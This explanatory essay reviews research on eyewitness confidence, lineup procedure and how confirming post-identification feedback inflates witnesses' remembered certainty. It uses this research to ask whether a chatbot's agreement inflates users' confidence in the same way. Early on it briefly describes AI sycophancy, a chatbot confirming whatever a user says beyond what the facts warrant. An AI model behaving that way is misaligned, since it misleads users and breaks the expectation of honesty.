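# Does an AI assistant's agreement inflate users' confidence as confirming feedback inflates eyewitnesses' confidence?

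## What a person's stated confidence can tell us about accuracy

In psychology, confidence is a person's own estimate of how likely their answer is to be right. Other people rely on it heavily, often because they have little other evidence. A juror, for example, can hear how sure a witness sounds but cannot inspect the witness's memory. Psychologists have studied eyewitness confidence since the 1970s. They have found that, under good conditions, the confidence a witness states immediately after picking someone out is a useful guide to whether the witness is right. However, a passing remark from a police officer confirming the choice can raise the confidence the witness reports later without making the identification more accurate. People now also bring their answers to AI assistants, which often reply with similar confirmation. It is not obvious whether these replies affect users' confidence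 in the same way.

Suppose a woman who saw a robbery is looking at six photographs in a police station. She hesitates, then picks the fourth man and says she is about 60% sure. The officer says, "Good, you identified the suspect." By the trial she is certain, and she remembers having been certain all along.

Suppose a man is about 60% sure that he can deduct the cost of a home office from his taxes. He tells a chatbot that he can, and it replies that he is right. When his wife asks about it that evening, he tells her there is no doubt.

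Both of them received confirming feedback, a message stating or implying that a person's answer was right. The feedback didn't change whether their answers were right. The man may still have good reason to be more confident, since a chatbot may well have accurate information about the tax rules. But AI models also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. A chatbot's "yes, that's right" can therefore depend more on what the user has just said than on the model's information about the question.

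### Initial, current and retrospective confidence

Ronald Cotton spent more than ten years in prison for a rape he did not commit, and his case shows how much a witness's stated confidence can depend on when the witness is asked. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, describe how the victim, Jennifer Thompson, hesitated over a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before she said "I think this is the guy". The police then encouraged her, and at the trial in 1985 she identified Cotton with confidence. In 2000, after DNA evidence had cleared him, she wrote in a newspaper that she had been "completely confident" when she looked at the photographs.

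When she looked at the photographs, she expressed initial confidence, which is how sure a person says they are right after answering, before anyone has responded. In court she expressed current confidence, which is how sure a person says they are now, after a reply that may have given them evidence. The newspaper article reported her retrospective confidence, which is how sure a person later says they were when they first answered.

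Someone who learns that an expert agrees with them should become more confident in their answer. But they shouldn't revise their report of how confident they were earlier (their retrospective confidence), because the new information can't change how sure they were at the time. Predictions people make before a task are a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification*, Handler and Frühholz (2021) asked people to predict how well they would do in a search through police photographs, and the predictions were unrelated to the results.

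Confidence can also be good in two ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When calibration is perfect, 80% of the answers people give with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. One can change while the other stays the same. Suppose two hundred people answer a question, half of them fairly sure and half not, and all are then told they were right. If the news adds 15 percentage points to everyone's confidence, calibration changes but discrimination doesn't.

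| Group | People | Right answers | Confidence before the reply | Confidence after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sure | 100 | 40 | 40% | 55% |
| More sure | 100 | 80 | 80% | 95% |

Calibration is perfect before the reply and poor after it. Anyone who then takes the 95% at face value expects five errors in a hundred and gets twenty. Discrimination is unchanged. Before the reply, average confidence is 66.7% among the people who were right and 50% among those who were wrong. Afterwards the averages are 81.7% and 65%, so the gap is still 16.7 points. A listener who only wants to know whom to trust should still pick someone from the more confident group, and will do as well as before. A listener who knows that the reply added 15 points can even subtract them. No subtraction would help if the reply had raised confidence more among the people who were wrong than among those who were right,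 so it matters a great deal whether feedback damages calibration or discrimination.

### How a lineup works

A photo lineup contains one suspect, who the police think may have committed the crime, and at least five fillers, people who resemble the suspect but whom the police know to be innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup by picking nobody. Fillers work like the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. A witness who guesses from six photographs will pick a filler five times out of six, and the police will know the pick is wrong.

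When a witness picks the suspect, accuracy is harder to judge, because in a real investigation nobody knows whether the suspect did it. Experimenters solve this by staging the crime. For example, they show volunteers a film of a theft and then one of two lineups. A culprit-present lineup includes the thief. A culprit-absent lineup replaces the thief with another innocent person, so the only correct response is to reject the lineup. When Wixted and Wells wrote, DNA testing had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States since 1989. Eyewitness misidentification had played a part in over 70% of them, and in those misidentifications the culprit was not in the lineup.

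Wixted and Wells call a lineup procedure "pristine" if it meets five conditions. The lineup contains only one suspect. The suspect does not stand out, as he would if the witness had described a moustache and only he had one. The witness hears beforehand that the culprit may not be in the lineup. The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is, so cannot steer the witness or show approval of the choice. The officer records the witness's confidence as soon as the witness makes a choice, before anything else can affect it. These conditions are meant to make the witness's memory the main influence on both the choice and the confidence in it.

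### How accurate confident witnesses are

What a court wants to know is how likely a suspect is to be guilty, given that a witness has picked him with a certain degree of confidence. To estimate this from experiments, researchers take one level of confidence at a time. They count the witnesses who picked the culprit from a culprit-present lineup (G) and the witnesses who picked anyone at all from a culprit-absent lineup (F). In a fair lineup of n people, about one in n of those wrong picks would fall on the innocent suspect. With equal numbers of the two kinds of lineup, this gives

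accuracy of suspect identifications = G / (G + F/n)

and witnesses who picked at random would score 50%.

Wixted and Wells applied this measure to 15 experiments whose lineups were designed to be fair and whose witnesses rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Suspect identifications were right 63.7% of the time when witnesses rated their confidence at 20 or less, and 97.1% of the time when they rated it at 90 or more. Accuracy varied much less across the experiments at high confidence (94.2% to 99.7%) than at low confidence (37.5% to 83.3%).

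The 97% is higher than the share of very confident witnesses who were right, because the formula divides the number of wrong picks from culprit-absent lineups by the number of people in each lineup. Suppose 100 witnesses are at least 90% confident, and 85 of them pick the culprit while the other 15 pick someone from a six-person lineup without the culprit. They are right 85% of the time, but the formula counts only 15/6, or 2.5, of the errors, and 85 out of 87.5 is 97%. Real results are similar. In an experiment that Neil Brewer and Gary Wells published in 2006, 84.9% of all picks made with 90 to 100% confidence were right, compared with 26.6% of those made with 0 to 20% confidence.

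The higher figure is the right one for a court, because fillers are known to be innocent and aren't prosecuted. The lower figure, which counts filler picks as errors, is a fairer comparison for AI users, because most of their possible errors haven't been identified in advance. Someone with a question about his taxes, for example, isn't choosing among answers that include known wrong ones. Even by this stricter measure, when Wixted and Wells averaged the same 15 experiments, eyewitnesses' stated confidence matched their share of right answers almost perfectly.

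Staged crimes have no victims and no consequences, so evidence from real investigations matters too. In 2013, officers in Houston showed 348 lineups to actual witnesses without knowing who the suspect was. Witnesses who called themselves "positive" picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers and one suspect, so 17 filler picks suggest that about three of the 72 suspects picked were innocent and the other 69, or 96%, were guilty. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) compared a more formal version of this estimate with a laboratory experiment with 6,230 participants, in which the experimenters knew who was guilty. Both put the accuracy of high-confidence identifications at about 97%. The Houston figure still depends on assumptions, above all that the lineups were fair, but its agreement with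 the laboratory result is reassuring.

### Why older studies found a weak link

Courts, by contrast, had been told that certainty and accuracy were barely related. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Georgia cited a scientifically documented "lack of correlation" between the two and told judges to stop inviting jurors to consider how certain a witness was. That view was based on early studies, which had mostly found correlations between 0 and .20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A 1995 review found a higher correlation of .41 for choosers, the witnesses who pick someone, but many later authors still cited the review as proof that the link was weak.

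In 1996 Peter Juslin and two colleagues showed that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when calibration is perfect, depending on how people's ratings are spread over the confidence scale. If half of a group say they are 70% sure and half say 80%, and exactly 70% and 80% of them are right, calibration is perfect but the correlation is .12. If half say 10% and half say 90%, again with perfect calibration, the correlation is .80.

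The correlation of .12 correctly reflects poor discrimination in that group, because confidence can't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones if everyone is about equally sure. But a juror with a single witness in front of her needs to know how often people who say 80% are right, and a correlation doesn't measure that. Wixted and Wells made this point using the original results of three of the experiments behind the 1995 review, whose correlations averaged .37. They calculated the accuracy of suspect identifications at each level of confidence and found that it was 61.4% at the lowest level and 97.0% at the highest.

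### Why confidence follows accuracy

The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions on uncertain evidence. Each face in a lineup produces some feeling of a match with memory. The witness compares the strongest match with a series of internal thresholds. If it falls below the lowest threshold, the witness picks nobody. If it passes only the lowest, the witness picks that face with low confidence. The witness makes a high-confidence pick only if the match passes the highest threshold.

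The witness's memory is of the culprit's face, so in a fair lineup almost no other face can match it very strongly. Innocent faces fairly often match well enough for a low-confidence identification, but hardly ever well enough for a high-confidence one. In Wixted and Wells's illustration, 37% of culprit-present trials end in a correct high-confidence identification, and 2% of culprit-absent trials end in a false one, so high-confidence identifications are right 95% of the time. At low confidence, the two percentages are 13 and 9, and only 59% of identifications are right. Witnesses don't have to understand probability for this to work, as long as they have learned from ordinary life that when a face feels very familiar, they usually do know it.

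The argument depends on confidence coming only from the strength of the memory. Wixted and Wells point out that people asked for their confidence will probably use any clue they have. If a witness overhears that another witness picked the same man, her confidence will reflect that as well as her memory, and the theory no longer gives us reason to expect it to follow accuracy. An AI assistant's agreement is a similar second clue. The analogy is also limited because the theory is about recognising faces. Even before an assistant responds, a user's confidence about tax rules may follow accuracy less closely than a witness's confidence about a face.

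### Limits and disputes

Witnesses' confidence tracks their accuracy mainly when they pick someone from a lineup. Dutch police guidelines from 2013 told officers not to ask witnesses how sure they were, because "the answer is of no use", and three Dutch experiments had seemed to support this. Sauerland, Tupper and colleagues (2023) tested this view in *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure*. They showed 293 people a film of someone stealing a wallet at a bus stop. Ten minutes later, the participants saw an eight-person lineup, run by the Dutch police rules. The 71 people who picked someone had an average confidence of 79.5% and were right 77.5% of the time, and their confidence correlated with their accuracy at .41. Among the 222 who rejected the lineup, the correlation was only .19, and the most confident were badly overconfident.

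The earlier Dutch experiments combined these two groups, and most of them were small. When Sauerland and colleagues separated the groups in two of the old data sets, they found correlations between confidence and accuracy of .36 and .37 for choosers aged up to 40 and no reliable correlation for older ones. Each group had only 17 to 31 people, so the age difference may be due to chance, and an experiment with 2,670 adults found no such decline when the lineups were fair. Only nine choosers in the new study gave a confidence of 60% or less, so it provides little evidence about witnesses who are really unsure.

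Accuracy among confident witnesses also depends on how often suspects are guilty. Suppose half of suspects are guilty and a confident identification is right 97% of the time. Confident witnesses then identify about 32 guilty suspects for every innocent one. If the police are careless and only one suspect in ten is guilty, there are nine innocent suspects for every guilty one, and the ratio among those identified falls from 32 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1. The same witnesses, with the same confidence, are then right 78% of the time.

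Carelessness of this kind is plausible. Wixted and Wells cite a survey in which more than a third of American investigators thought they needed no evidence before putting someone in a lineup. In Houston, a statistical model of witnesses' choices estimated that only 35% of suspects were guilty. Wixted and Mickes tested the model on laboratory data without including which lineups contained the culprit. It estimated 45% when the true share was 50%, and 60% when it was 61%, which is reason to take the Houston figure seriously.

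Guilty pleas can also change how often confident identifications are right among the cases that reach trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 confident identifications, of which 98% are right. If all 200 innocent people insist on a trial but 97% of the guilty plead guilty, only 294 guilty defendants face a jury, and about 60% of the confident identifications at that stage are right. They add that under less extreme assumptions the figure rises to 96%.

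A biased lineup can make high-confidence identifications less accurate, and the witness's stated confidence won't reveal this. In one experiment, identifications at the top of the confidence scale were right 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% of the time with lineups in which the innocent suspect stood out. In another, the culprit had a distinctive mark such as a black eye. Accuracy at high confidence was about 66% when only the suspect in the lineup had the mark, and about 86% when all or none of the faces had it. Even 86% is well below the usual 95% or more, and Wixted and Wells acknowledge that they see no obvious reason for it. However, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warned readers not to turn "if the procedure is pristine" into "only if", since confidence can still indicate accuracy when one of the five conditions isn't met.

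Researchers disagree most about whether confidence still indicates accuracy when the witness had a poor view. Wixted and Mickes argue that witnesses mostly allow for bad light or a long distance by demanding a stronger match before they call themselves sure. In the experiment with 6,230 people, participants saw the culprit from a simulated distance of 10 to 210 feet. A third of those at 10 feet made a high-confidence identification of a suspect, compared with fewer than 3% of those at 210 feet. The high-confidence identifications made at 210 feet were still right 89% of the time.

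Other experiments have found that even high confidence can be unreliable when memory is very weak. In one, memory was close to useless at a distance of 20 metres, and the 19 people who still identified a suspect with high confidence were right only 63% of the time. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, showed a theft to 1,055 children and adults through virtual-reality headsets. Memory for the thieves was weak in every group, and no adult identified a thief with the highest confidence. Among children aged five to eight, high-confidence identifications of the culprit were hardly more common than the estimated number for an innocent suspect (3.3% against 3.0% of lineups). So the adults mostly behaved as Wixted and Mickes would expect, by not claiming to be sure when their memory was weak, but the young children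 did not.

People also differ in how well they recognise faces, and an officer who writes down a witness's "100%" has no way of knowing how good that witness is at it. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

Berkowitz and colleagues are the sharpest critics of what they call the "confidence trumps all" message, and their main complaint concerns the wrongful convictions. Wixted and Wells write that most of the witnesses who misidentified people later cleared by DNA had low confidence at the start. If so, attention to initial confidence might have prevented many of these convictions. They cite a book by Brandon Garrett, but Garrett is one of the critics and reads his own data differently. He obtained trial records for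 161 of the cases. In 34 of them, or 21%, a witness testified to having been unsure at first. In 64, the witness had at first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. Most of the remaining cases have no record of initial confidence. Even in the 34, the evidence is what witnesses said at trial about how sure they had been earlier, and everyone in the dispute regards such retrospective confidence as unreliable. On this point the critics are right. Low initial confidence often went unheeded in the exoneration cases, but we can't tell from them how rare confident first mistakes are.

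Both camps distrust confidence expressed in the courtroom and treat low initial confidence as a warning. The critics add that something may have influenced a witness's memory before her first lineup. They describe a shop clerk who sees a man's police photograph in a newspaper, decides that this was his attacker, and then picks the same man from a lineup with complete confidence. The photograph has contaminated the clerk's confidence, even though the officer followed every rule. Similarly, if a user reads a chatbot's opinion before forming his own, he never has any initial confidence for a researcher to record.

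## How confirming feedback raises an eyewitness's confidence

In 1998 the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed that what a witness hears after a lineup can change how she describes the choice she made. Psychologists call this the post-identification feedback effect. Even if the lineup was well run and the witness formed her own view, an officer may later tell her that she picked the right man, or she may learn that prosecutors have charged him. Courts have long worried about what witnesses hear before a lineup, but they paid little attention to what witnesses hear afterwards, because a later remark cannot change the choice itself.

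### The original experiment

Wells and Bradfield showed volunteers a video of a gunman and then asked them to pick him out of a photo lineup. He wasn't in it, so every identification was wrong. The experimenters then divided the witnesses at random into three groups. They told one group, "Good, you identified the suspect." They told another that the suspect was someone else in the lineup, and gave his number. They gave the third group no feedback. All the witnesses then answered questions like those lawyers ask at a trial, including how certain they had been when they made the identification, how good their view of the gunman had been and how much attention they had paid to him.

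Witnesses who were told they were right remembered being more certain than witnesses who were told nothing. They also remembered having a better view and paying closer attention. Sydney Criminal Lawyers, in *It Was Him! Problems with Identification Evidence*, report that 50% of the witnesses who received confirming feedback said they had been "positive" about their choice, compared with 15% of those who received no feedback.

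Chance decided what each witness heard, so a difference this large almost certainly came from the feedback. Because the questions were about the past, which the feedback couldn't change, the difference must be an error. Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, calls the changed reports distortions for this reason.

The experiment showed that feedback inflates confidence. It could not show whether feedback also makes accurate witnesses harder to tell from mistaken ones, because all of its witnesses were mistaken.

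### What the witnesses saw and what the experimenters asked

Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, repeated the procedure with 253 students. Each student watched a one-minute video, filmed from the viewpoint of someone looking out of an office window, of a man on a roof working a large object into an air shaft. The man seems to notice that someone is watching, drops the object down the shaft and runs past the camera. After the video, the experimenter explained that he had planted a bomb. The students then saw six photographs, none of which showed him. The experimenter encouraged anyone who hesitated to pick the person as best they could, and all 253 chose someone.

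The students rated their certainty from 0% to 100%. The question began "At the time you identified the person from the photo lineup", so they were reporting retrospective confidence. They answered most of the other questions on a scale from 0 to 10, including how good their view had been, how much attention they had paid to the man's face, how easy the choice had been and how willing they would have been to testify.

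Students who received confirming feedback remembered being about 70% certain on average, and students who received none remembered being about 41% certain. To compare results measured on different scales, psychologists often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people in the same group differ from one another). The standard deviation here was about 25 percentage points, so

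d = (70.3 − 40.5) / 25.2 ≈ 1.2

By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### How large the effect is across experiments

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have found the same pattern. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) combined 20 experimental tests involving more than 2,400 witnesses and found large effects of confirming feedback on most measures, including certainty, view and attention. A larger meta-analysis (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) covered 20 published articles with about 7,000 participants. Slides from the National Academies, *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, give the 2014 meta-analysis's average effect size for six of the questions. The table lists these alongside the answers of the 253 students.

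| What witnesses rated | No feedback, 2003 | Confirming feedback, 2003 | Effect size (d), 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty at the time | 41% | 70% | 0.98 |
| Willingness to testify | 3.0 | 5.6 | 0.98 |
| Basis for making an identification | 4.6 | 6.4 | 0.90 |
| Ease of identifying the man | 3.6 | 6.0 | 0.86 |
| Quality of the view | 6.3 | 7.5 | 0.58 |
| Attention paid | 5.5 | 6.6 | 0.48 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.98 means that the average witness with confirming feedback remembers more certainty than about 84% of witnesses without it. The effects on view and attention are about half as large, so "large" fits them less well in the 2014 results than in the 2006 ones. They still matter, because the US Supreme Court has told judges to consider a witness's view, attention and certainty when deciding whether an identification is reliable, and one remark can improve the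 witness's reports of all three.

Jurors are most likely to believe very confident witnesses, and confirming feedback makes such witnesses several times more common. Smalarz reports that, in the 2014 meta-analysis, 6% of mistaken witnesses without feedback claimed at least 80% confidence, compared with 29% of those who received it. The average effect, a rise of 0.98 standard deviations, would produce a jump of about this size. On a bell curve, the top 6% of a group starts about 1.56 standard deviations above the average. If everyone's confidence rises by 0.98 standard deviations, the same cut-off is only 0.58 above the new average, and about 28% of the group passes it. Among the 253 students, the share who remembered being at least 90% certain rose from 2% to 23% with feedback.

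Smalarz cites experiments that found the effect in children, older people and witnesses who had rejected the lineup, as well as in students who watched videos. In *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* (2007), Wright and Skagerberg studied 134 witnesses to real crimes at an identification suite in the United Kingdom. The witnesses answered questions about their memory before and after they learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler, and learning this affected their answers. Real witnesses probably receive such feedback often. In a 2013 survey of 1,377 American police agencies, only 31% had lineups run by officers who did not know which person was the suspect. Even when the officer doesn't know, a witness can work out that she picked the suspect if he is later charged.

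### Negative feedback and factual questions

Douglass and Steblay found that, compared with no feedback, telling witnesses they were wrong had less effect than telling them they were right. In the 2003 experiment, students who were told that the suspect was someone else remembered being about 44% certain, while students who were told nothing remembered being about 41% certain. The difference was small enough to be due to chance (d = 0.13). On the other nine questions combined, the students told that the suspect was someone else scored slightly lower than those given no feedback, but that difference was also small enough to be due to chance.

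Wells and colleagues suggest that people accept good news about themselves more readily than bad news. They cite a study of the euro's rise and fall, in which Europeans tended to think they had seen a change coming only when it suited them. A witness wants to have picked the right man, so she may adjust her memories to fit the news that she did but resist the news that she didn't. The 2003 experiment did not test this idea.

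Feedback also has less effect on answers to factual questions. Douglass and Steblay found smaller effects on "so-called objective measures", such as how long the culprit was in view. People estimate durations badly from memory, but they can check an estimate against what they remember of the event. They have less to check against when asked how certain they felt.

### Why witnesses' memories of their certainty change

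Wells and Bradfield proposed that most witnesses don't form a clear impression at the time of how certain they are or how well they can see. When someone asks later, the witness has no stored answer, so she works one out from whatever clues she has. Feedback is an especially clear clue. Wells and colleagues imagine a witness thinking, "I must have had a good view because I apparently identified the right person."

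Witnesses who pick the right person usually had a better view than those who don't, and were more certain at the time. So a witness who can't remember how certain she was could reasonably take being told she was right as evidence that she was certain. She goes wrong if what she was told is false, or if she mistakes her guess about her past certainty for a memory.

An experiment by Carolyn Semmler, Neil Brewer and Wells provides some support for this explanation. After confirming feedback, they asked some witnesses how confident they had been when they made the identification and others how confident they were now. The first group averaged 74.4 and the second 72.5, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If the witnesses could remember their initial confidence, those asked about the past should have given a lower figure. They seem to have assumed that they had been about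 as sure then as they were now, or some of them may have answered the easier question about the present. In either case, their answers were a poor measure of their initial confidence.

### Reflection, delay and awareness

If feedback works because witnesses have no clear impression of their certainty, making them form one beforehand should reduce its effect. Wells and Bradfield tested this in *Distortions in Eyewitnesses' Recollections* (1999), with 156 people who had all picked the wrong person. After the identification but before any feedback, some spent three minutes thinking privately about how confident they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. This removed most of the effect of feedback.

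This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the witnesses reflected before the feedback and gained no new information about the crime by doing so. Smalarz later applied the same idea by having some witnesses answer questions on video about the crime and their identification before they received feedback, but this did not appear to stop the feedback from influencing the people who later judged their testimony. So it is less clear that forming an early impression reliably keeps a witness's later account unchanged.

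Time alone doesn't seem to reduce the effect of feedback as deliberate reflection does. In a 2003 study by Wells and colleagues, students who were told at once that they were right, and questioned at once, remembered being 64% certain on average. The average was 76% among those told at once but questioned two days later, and 71% among those who waited two days for both. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected later feedback to have less effect because the students would have had time to think about how certain they were. Apparently the students hadn't thought about it, although they knew that they would face more questions about the video.

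The same results count against the explanation that witnesses store an impression of their certainty and feedback only temporarily blocks their access to it. In an earlier experiment on memory for faces, misleading labels led people to pick the wrong faces straight afterwards but had no effect after 48 hours. If feedback worked the same way, students who answered two days later should have recovered their original impressions and reported less certainty, but their average was, if anything, higher. The evidence on delay is limited, because the feedback experiment had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of delayed questioning, and witnesses in real cases may wait months rather than two days.

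Witnesses are also poor judges of whether feedback has influenced them. At the end of the 2003 experiment, 65% of the students who had received confirming feedback denied that it had affected their answer about certainty. Yet these students remembered being 67% certain on average, compared with 41% among students who denied being influenced by disconfirming feedback. This 26-point gap was about as large as the 29-point gap among students who admitted an influence (76% versus 47%).

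This fits the idea that witnesses construct their answers when someone asks. A student who remembered feeling 40% certain could have noticed that an answer of 70% was higher, but one with no such memory has nothing to compare her answer with. This also means that a lawyer can't ask a witness whether feedback affected her and rely on the answer.

### Does it matter who gives the feedback?

In most of these experiments the feedback came from the person who ran the lineup, and witnesses could reasonably assume that this person knew the answer. But agreement from another witness, who has no such authority, can also raise confidence. In a 1994 experiment, Elizabeth Luus and Wells staged a crime in front of pairs of people, separated them and showed each of them a lineup that didn't include the culprit. The experimenter then told some witnesses that their partner had made the same choice. These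 witnesses generally became more certain than those who heard nothing, although their partner had no better information than they did. Witnesses who heard that their partner had chosen someone else became less certain.

*When Snitches Corroborate*, by Erickson, Lampinen and colleagues, is a harder test because the feedback comes from a source with a motive to lie. Students, one at a time, witnessed a staged theft. After the experimenter left the room, a woman came in, looked through some boxes for about 15 seconds and walked out with a laptop. The student then picked someone from a lineup that did not include the thief. Two days later the experimenter phoned with news about a man called Tom Armstrong, who had been in possession of the laptop and said he had bought it for $100.

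Some of the 193 students heard that Armstrong had named the seller and that she was the woman they had picked. Others heard that he had named a different woman. A third group heard that he had refused to name anyone, but that the woman they had picked had confessed. The rest heard only that he had refused. All of them then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how certain they had been when they made the identification.

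| News the students received | Average certainty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| The woman they picked had confessed | 4.76 |
| Armstrong named the woman they picked | 4.41 |
| Armstrong named nobody | 4.13 |
| Armstrong named someone else | 3.79 |

According to the abstract, confirmation from an informant "has the same effect as a confession", but this overstates the result. Neither raised students' certainty reliably above that of students who received no feedback. The only reliable difference was between students who heard of a confession and those who heard that Armstrong had named someone else. Compared with no feedback, the effect sizes were about 0.2 for the informant and 0.5 for the confession, far below the average of 0.98 in the 2014 meta-analysis. But with an average of only 48 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed real effects of that size. It therefore can't show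 that an untrustworthy source has no effect, or that it has as much effect as a trustworthy one.

The students also may not have distrusted Armstrong at all. Erickson and colleagues cite experiments in which mock jurors read that a prison informant or an accomplice had heard the defendant confess. This testimony led to more guilty verdicts even when the jurors knew that the informant would get five years off his sentence for giving it. They tended to explain his testimony by saying, for example, that he wanted to help. People can evidently know that a source has a motive to mislead them and still not take it into account. Someone who knows that a chatbot tends to flatter might make the same mistake, although verdicts about a stranger are only indirect evidence about people's confidence in their own answers.

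Erickson and colleagues suggest that confirming feedback had so little effect because their participants, who were students, had seen the thief in person and remembered her well. This is possible, since feedback should matter less to someone with a strong memory. However, the thief was not in the lineup, so even an excellent memory would have given the students little reason to be sure of the woman they picked. Students who received no feedback also rated their certainty near the middle of the scale, so feedback had plenty of room to raise it.

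### Feedback when witnesses recognise someone and when they guess

Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, provide better evidence on the role of memory. They used a statistical model that estimates how often people choose by recognising the culprit and how often they guess. In a six-person lineup that includes the culprit, a witness recognises him with probability d_P. If she doesn't, she may pick him because his photograph stands out, with probability b. If that doesn't happen either, she picks someone at random with probability g, and has a one in six chance of landing on the culprit. Otherwise she rejects the lineup. This gives

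P(picks the culprit) = d_P + (1 − d_P) × [b + (1 − b) × g/6]

Bell and colleagues tested the model on 1,565 people, who watched a video of four football fans attacking a rival fan at a bus station. Each person then saw four lineups, two with one of the attackers and two without. The estimates were about 0.30 for d_P, 0.06 for b and 0.55 for g. With these values, the formula predicts that people would pick the culprit from 40% of the lineups that included him, which matches the observed rate. The estimates also imply that about a quarter of these correct identifications came from a guess or an unfair photograph rather than recognition.

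After each choice, a message on the screen told people either that most others had given the same answer or that most had given a different one. The computer picked the message at random, regardless of whether the choice was correct. People then rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They gave ratings above 70% after 45% of the messages of agreement and 19% of the messages of disagreement. Because the message came after the choice, it could not affect how often people recognised the culprit or guessed. Bell and colleagues used this to check their model. The model passed, with estimates of both rates that were almost the same after either message.

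These ratings measure current confidence, unlike the retrospective reports in the earlier experiments. Some of the difference may therefore be reasonable, since agreement from most other people is normally evidence that an answer is right. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much of the difference came from positive messages raising confidence and how much from negative ones lowering it. Each person saw both kinds of message, which may have made the contrast more striking than it would be for a witness who hears a single remark.

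The messages mattered less when people had a memory to rely on, as the cue-based explanation predicts. According to the model, when people recognised the culprit or correctly detected that he was absent, high confidence was 72% as common after a negative message as after a positive one. When they guessed, it was 24% as common if they picked someone and 33% as common if they rejected the lineup.

This contrast arises partly because the change is expressed as a proportion. Among people who picked the culprit, 39% were highly confident after a negative message and 60% after a positive one, a difference of 21 percentage points. Among people who picked a filler, which counts as a guess in the model, the figures were 11% and 35%, a difference of 24 points. The messages affected confidence in right and wrong picks about equally in percentage points, but the proportional change was much greater for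 wrong picks because so few of the people who made them were highly confident after a negative message.

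## When raised confidence stops separating right from wrong

Every witness in Wells and Bradfield's experiment was mistaken, so the experiment did not test whether feedback raises accurate witnesses' confidence as much. If it does, we can still use confidence to judge which of two witnesses is more likely to be right, as in the earlier example where everyone gained 15 percentage points.

Confidence becomes less informative when it rises more among people who are wrong than among people who are right. An equal rise can have the same effect if it pushes people to the top of the scale. If a reply adds 60 points to everyone's confidence, up to a maximum of 100%, someone who starts at 40% and someone who starts at 80% both report 100%, and a listener can no longer tell them apart.

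### An invented example

Suppose 100 accurate and 100 mistaken witnesses all hear that they picked the right man. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate witnesses who are highly confident | 70 | 85 |
| Mistaken witnesses who are highly confident | 10 | 50 |
| Share of highly confident witnesses who are right | 70/80 = 87.5% | 85/135 = 63% |
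| Likelihood ratio of high confidence | 70/10 = 7 | 85/50 = 1.7 |

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more common high confidence is among people who are right than among people who are wrong. At a ratio of 1, high confidence carries no information about who is right. A juror who believes every highly confident witness wrongly believes one in eight of them before feedback and more than one in three afterwards.

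In this example, less confident witnesses are about as likely to be right after feedback as before it. Before feedback, 30 of the 120 less confident witnesses (25%) are right. Afterwards, 15 of 65 (23%) are. A witness who is still unsure after hearing that she was right is probably wrong, but jurors now see far fewer such witnesses.

The drop from 87.5% to 63% does not by itself prove that discrimination has fallen, because an equal rise in everyone's confidence would also put more mistaken witnesses above a fixed cutoff. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a rise of about 1.3 standard deviations would turn 10 highly confident mistaken witnesses into 50. The same rise would turn the 70 highly confident accurate witnesses into about 96, and only 66% of the highly confident witnesses would then be right. But a listener could get back to 70 accurate and 10 mistaken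 witnesses by requiring that much more confidence before believing anyone.

In the table, only 85 accurate witnesses are highly confident after feedback, so their confidence rose less than that of the mistaken ones. If the listener now raises her mark until only 10 mistaken witnesses pass, about 40 accurate ones pass, down from 70 before. Lowering the mark to include the other 30 would also let in more mistaken witnesses.

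The experiment with the football fans shows a milder case. When Bell and colleagues told people that most others disagreed with them, high confidence was 3.5 times as common among those who picked a culprit as among those who picked a filler. The ratio was only 1.7 when people were told that others agreed. On the same bell-curve assumption, the distance between the two groups shrank from about 0.9 to 0.6 standard deviations. So the ratio fell partly because confidence separated the groups less well, and partly because more people in both groups passed the 70% mark.

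### Comparing accurate and mistaken witnesses

In 2002 Amy Bradfield, Gary Wells and Elizabeth Olson tested whether feedback affects accurate and mistaken witnesses differently. To control accuracy, they showed some of their 245 witnesses a lineup that included the culprit and the others one that did not. Some witnesses then received confirming feedback and the rest received none, before all reported their retrospective confidence.

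Feedback raised this confidence more among mistaken witnesses. Bhaskara (2015), in *Differential Effects of Confirming Post-Identification Feedback on Eyewitness Testimony-Relevant Judgments*, reports that it did not reliably affect the certainty of accurate ones. Certainty was still informative after feedback, but much less so, as its correlation with accuracy was .58 among witnesses without feedback and .37 among those with it. Correlation is a reasonable measure of how well certainty separates accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, but not of how well their certainty matches their actual rate of accuracy. If about half of the witnesses were accurate, the average certainty of the two groups differed by about 1.4 standard deviations without feedback and 0.8 with it.

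Bhaskara adds that Charman and Wells obtained the same result in 2012. The 2014 meta-analysis also found that, on most questions, feedback affected accurate witnesses less than inaccurate ones.
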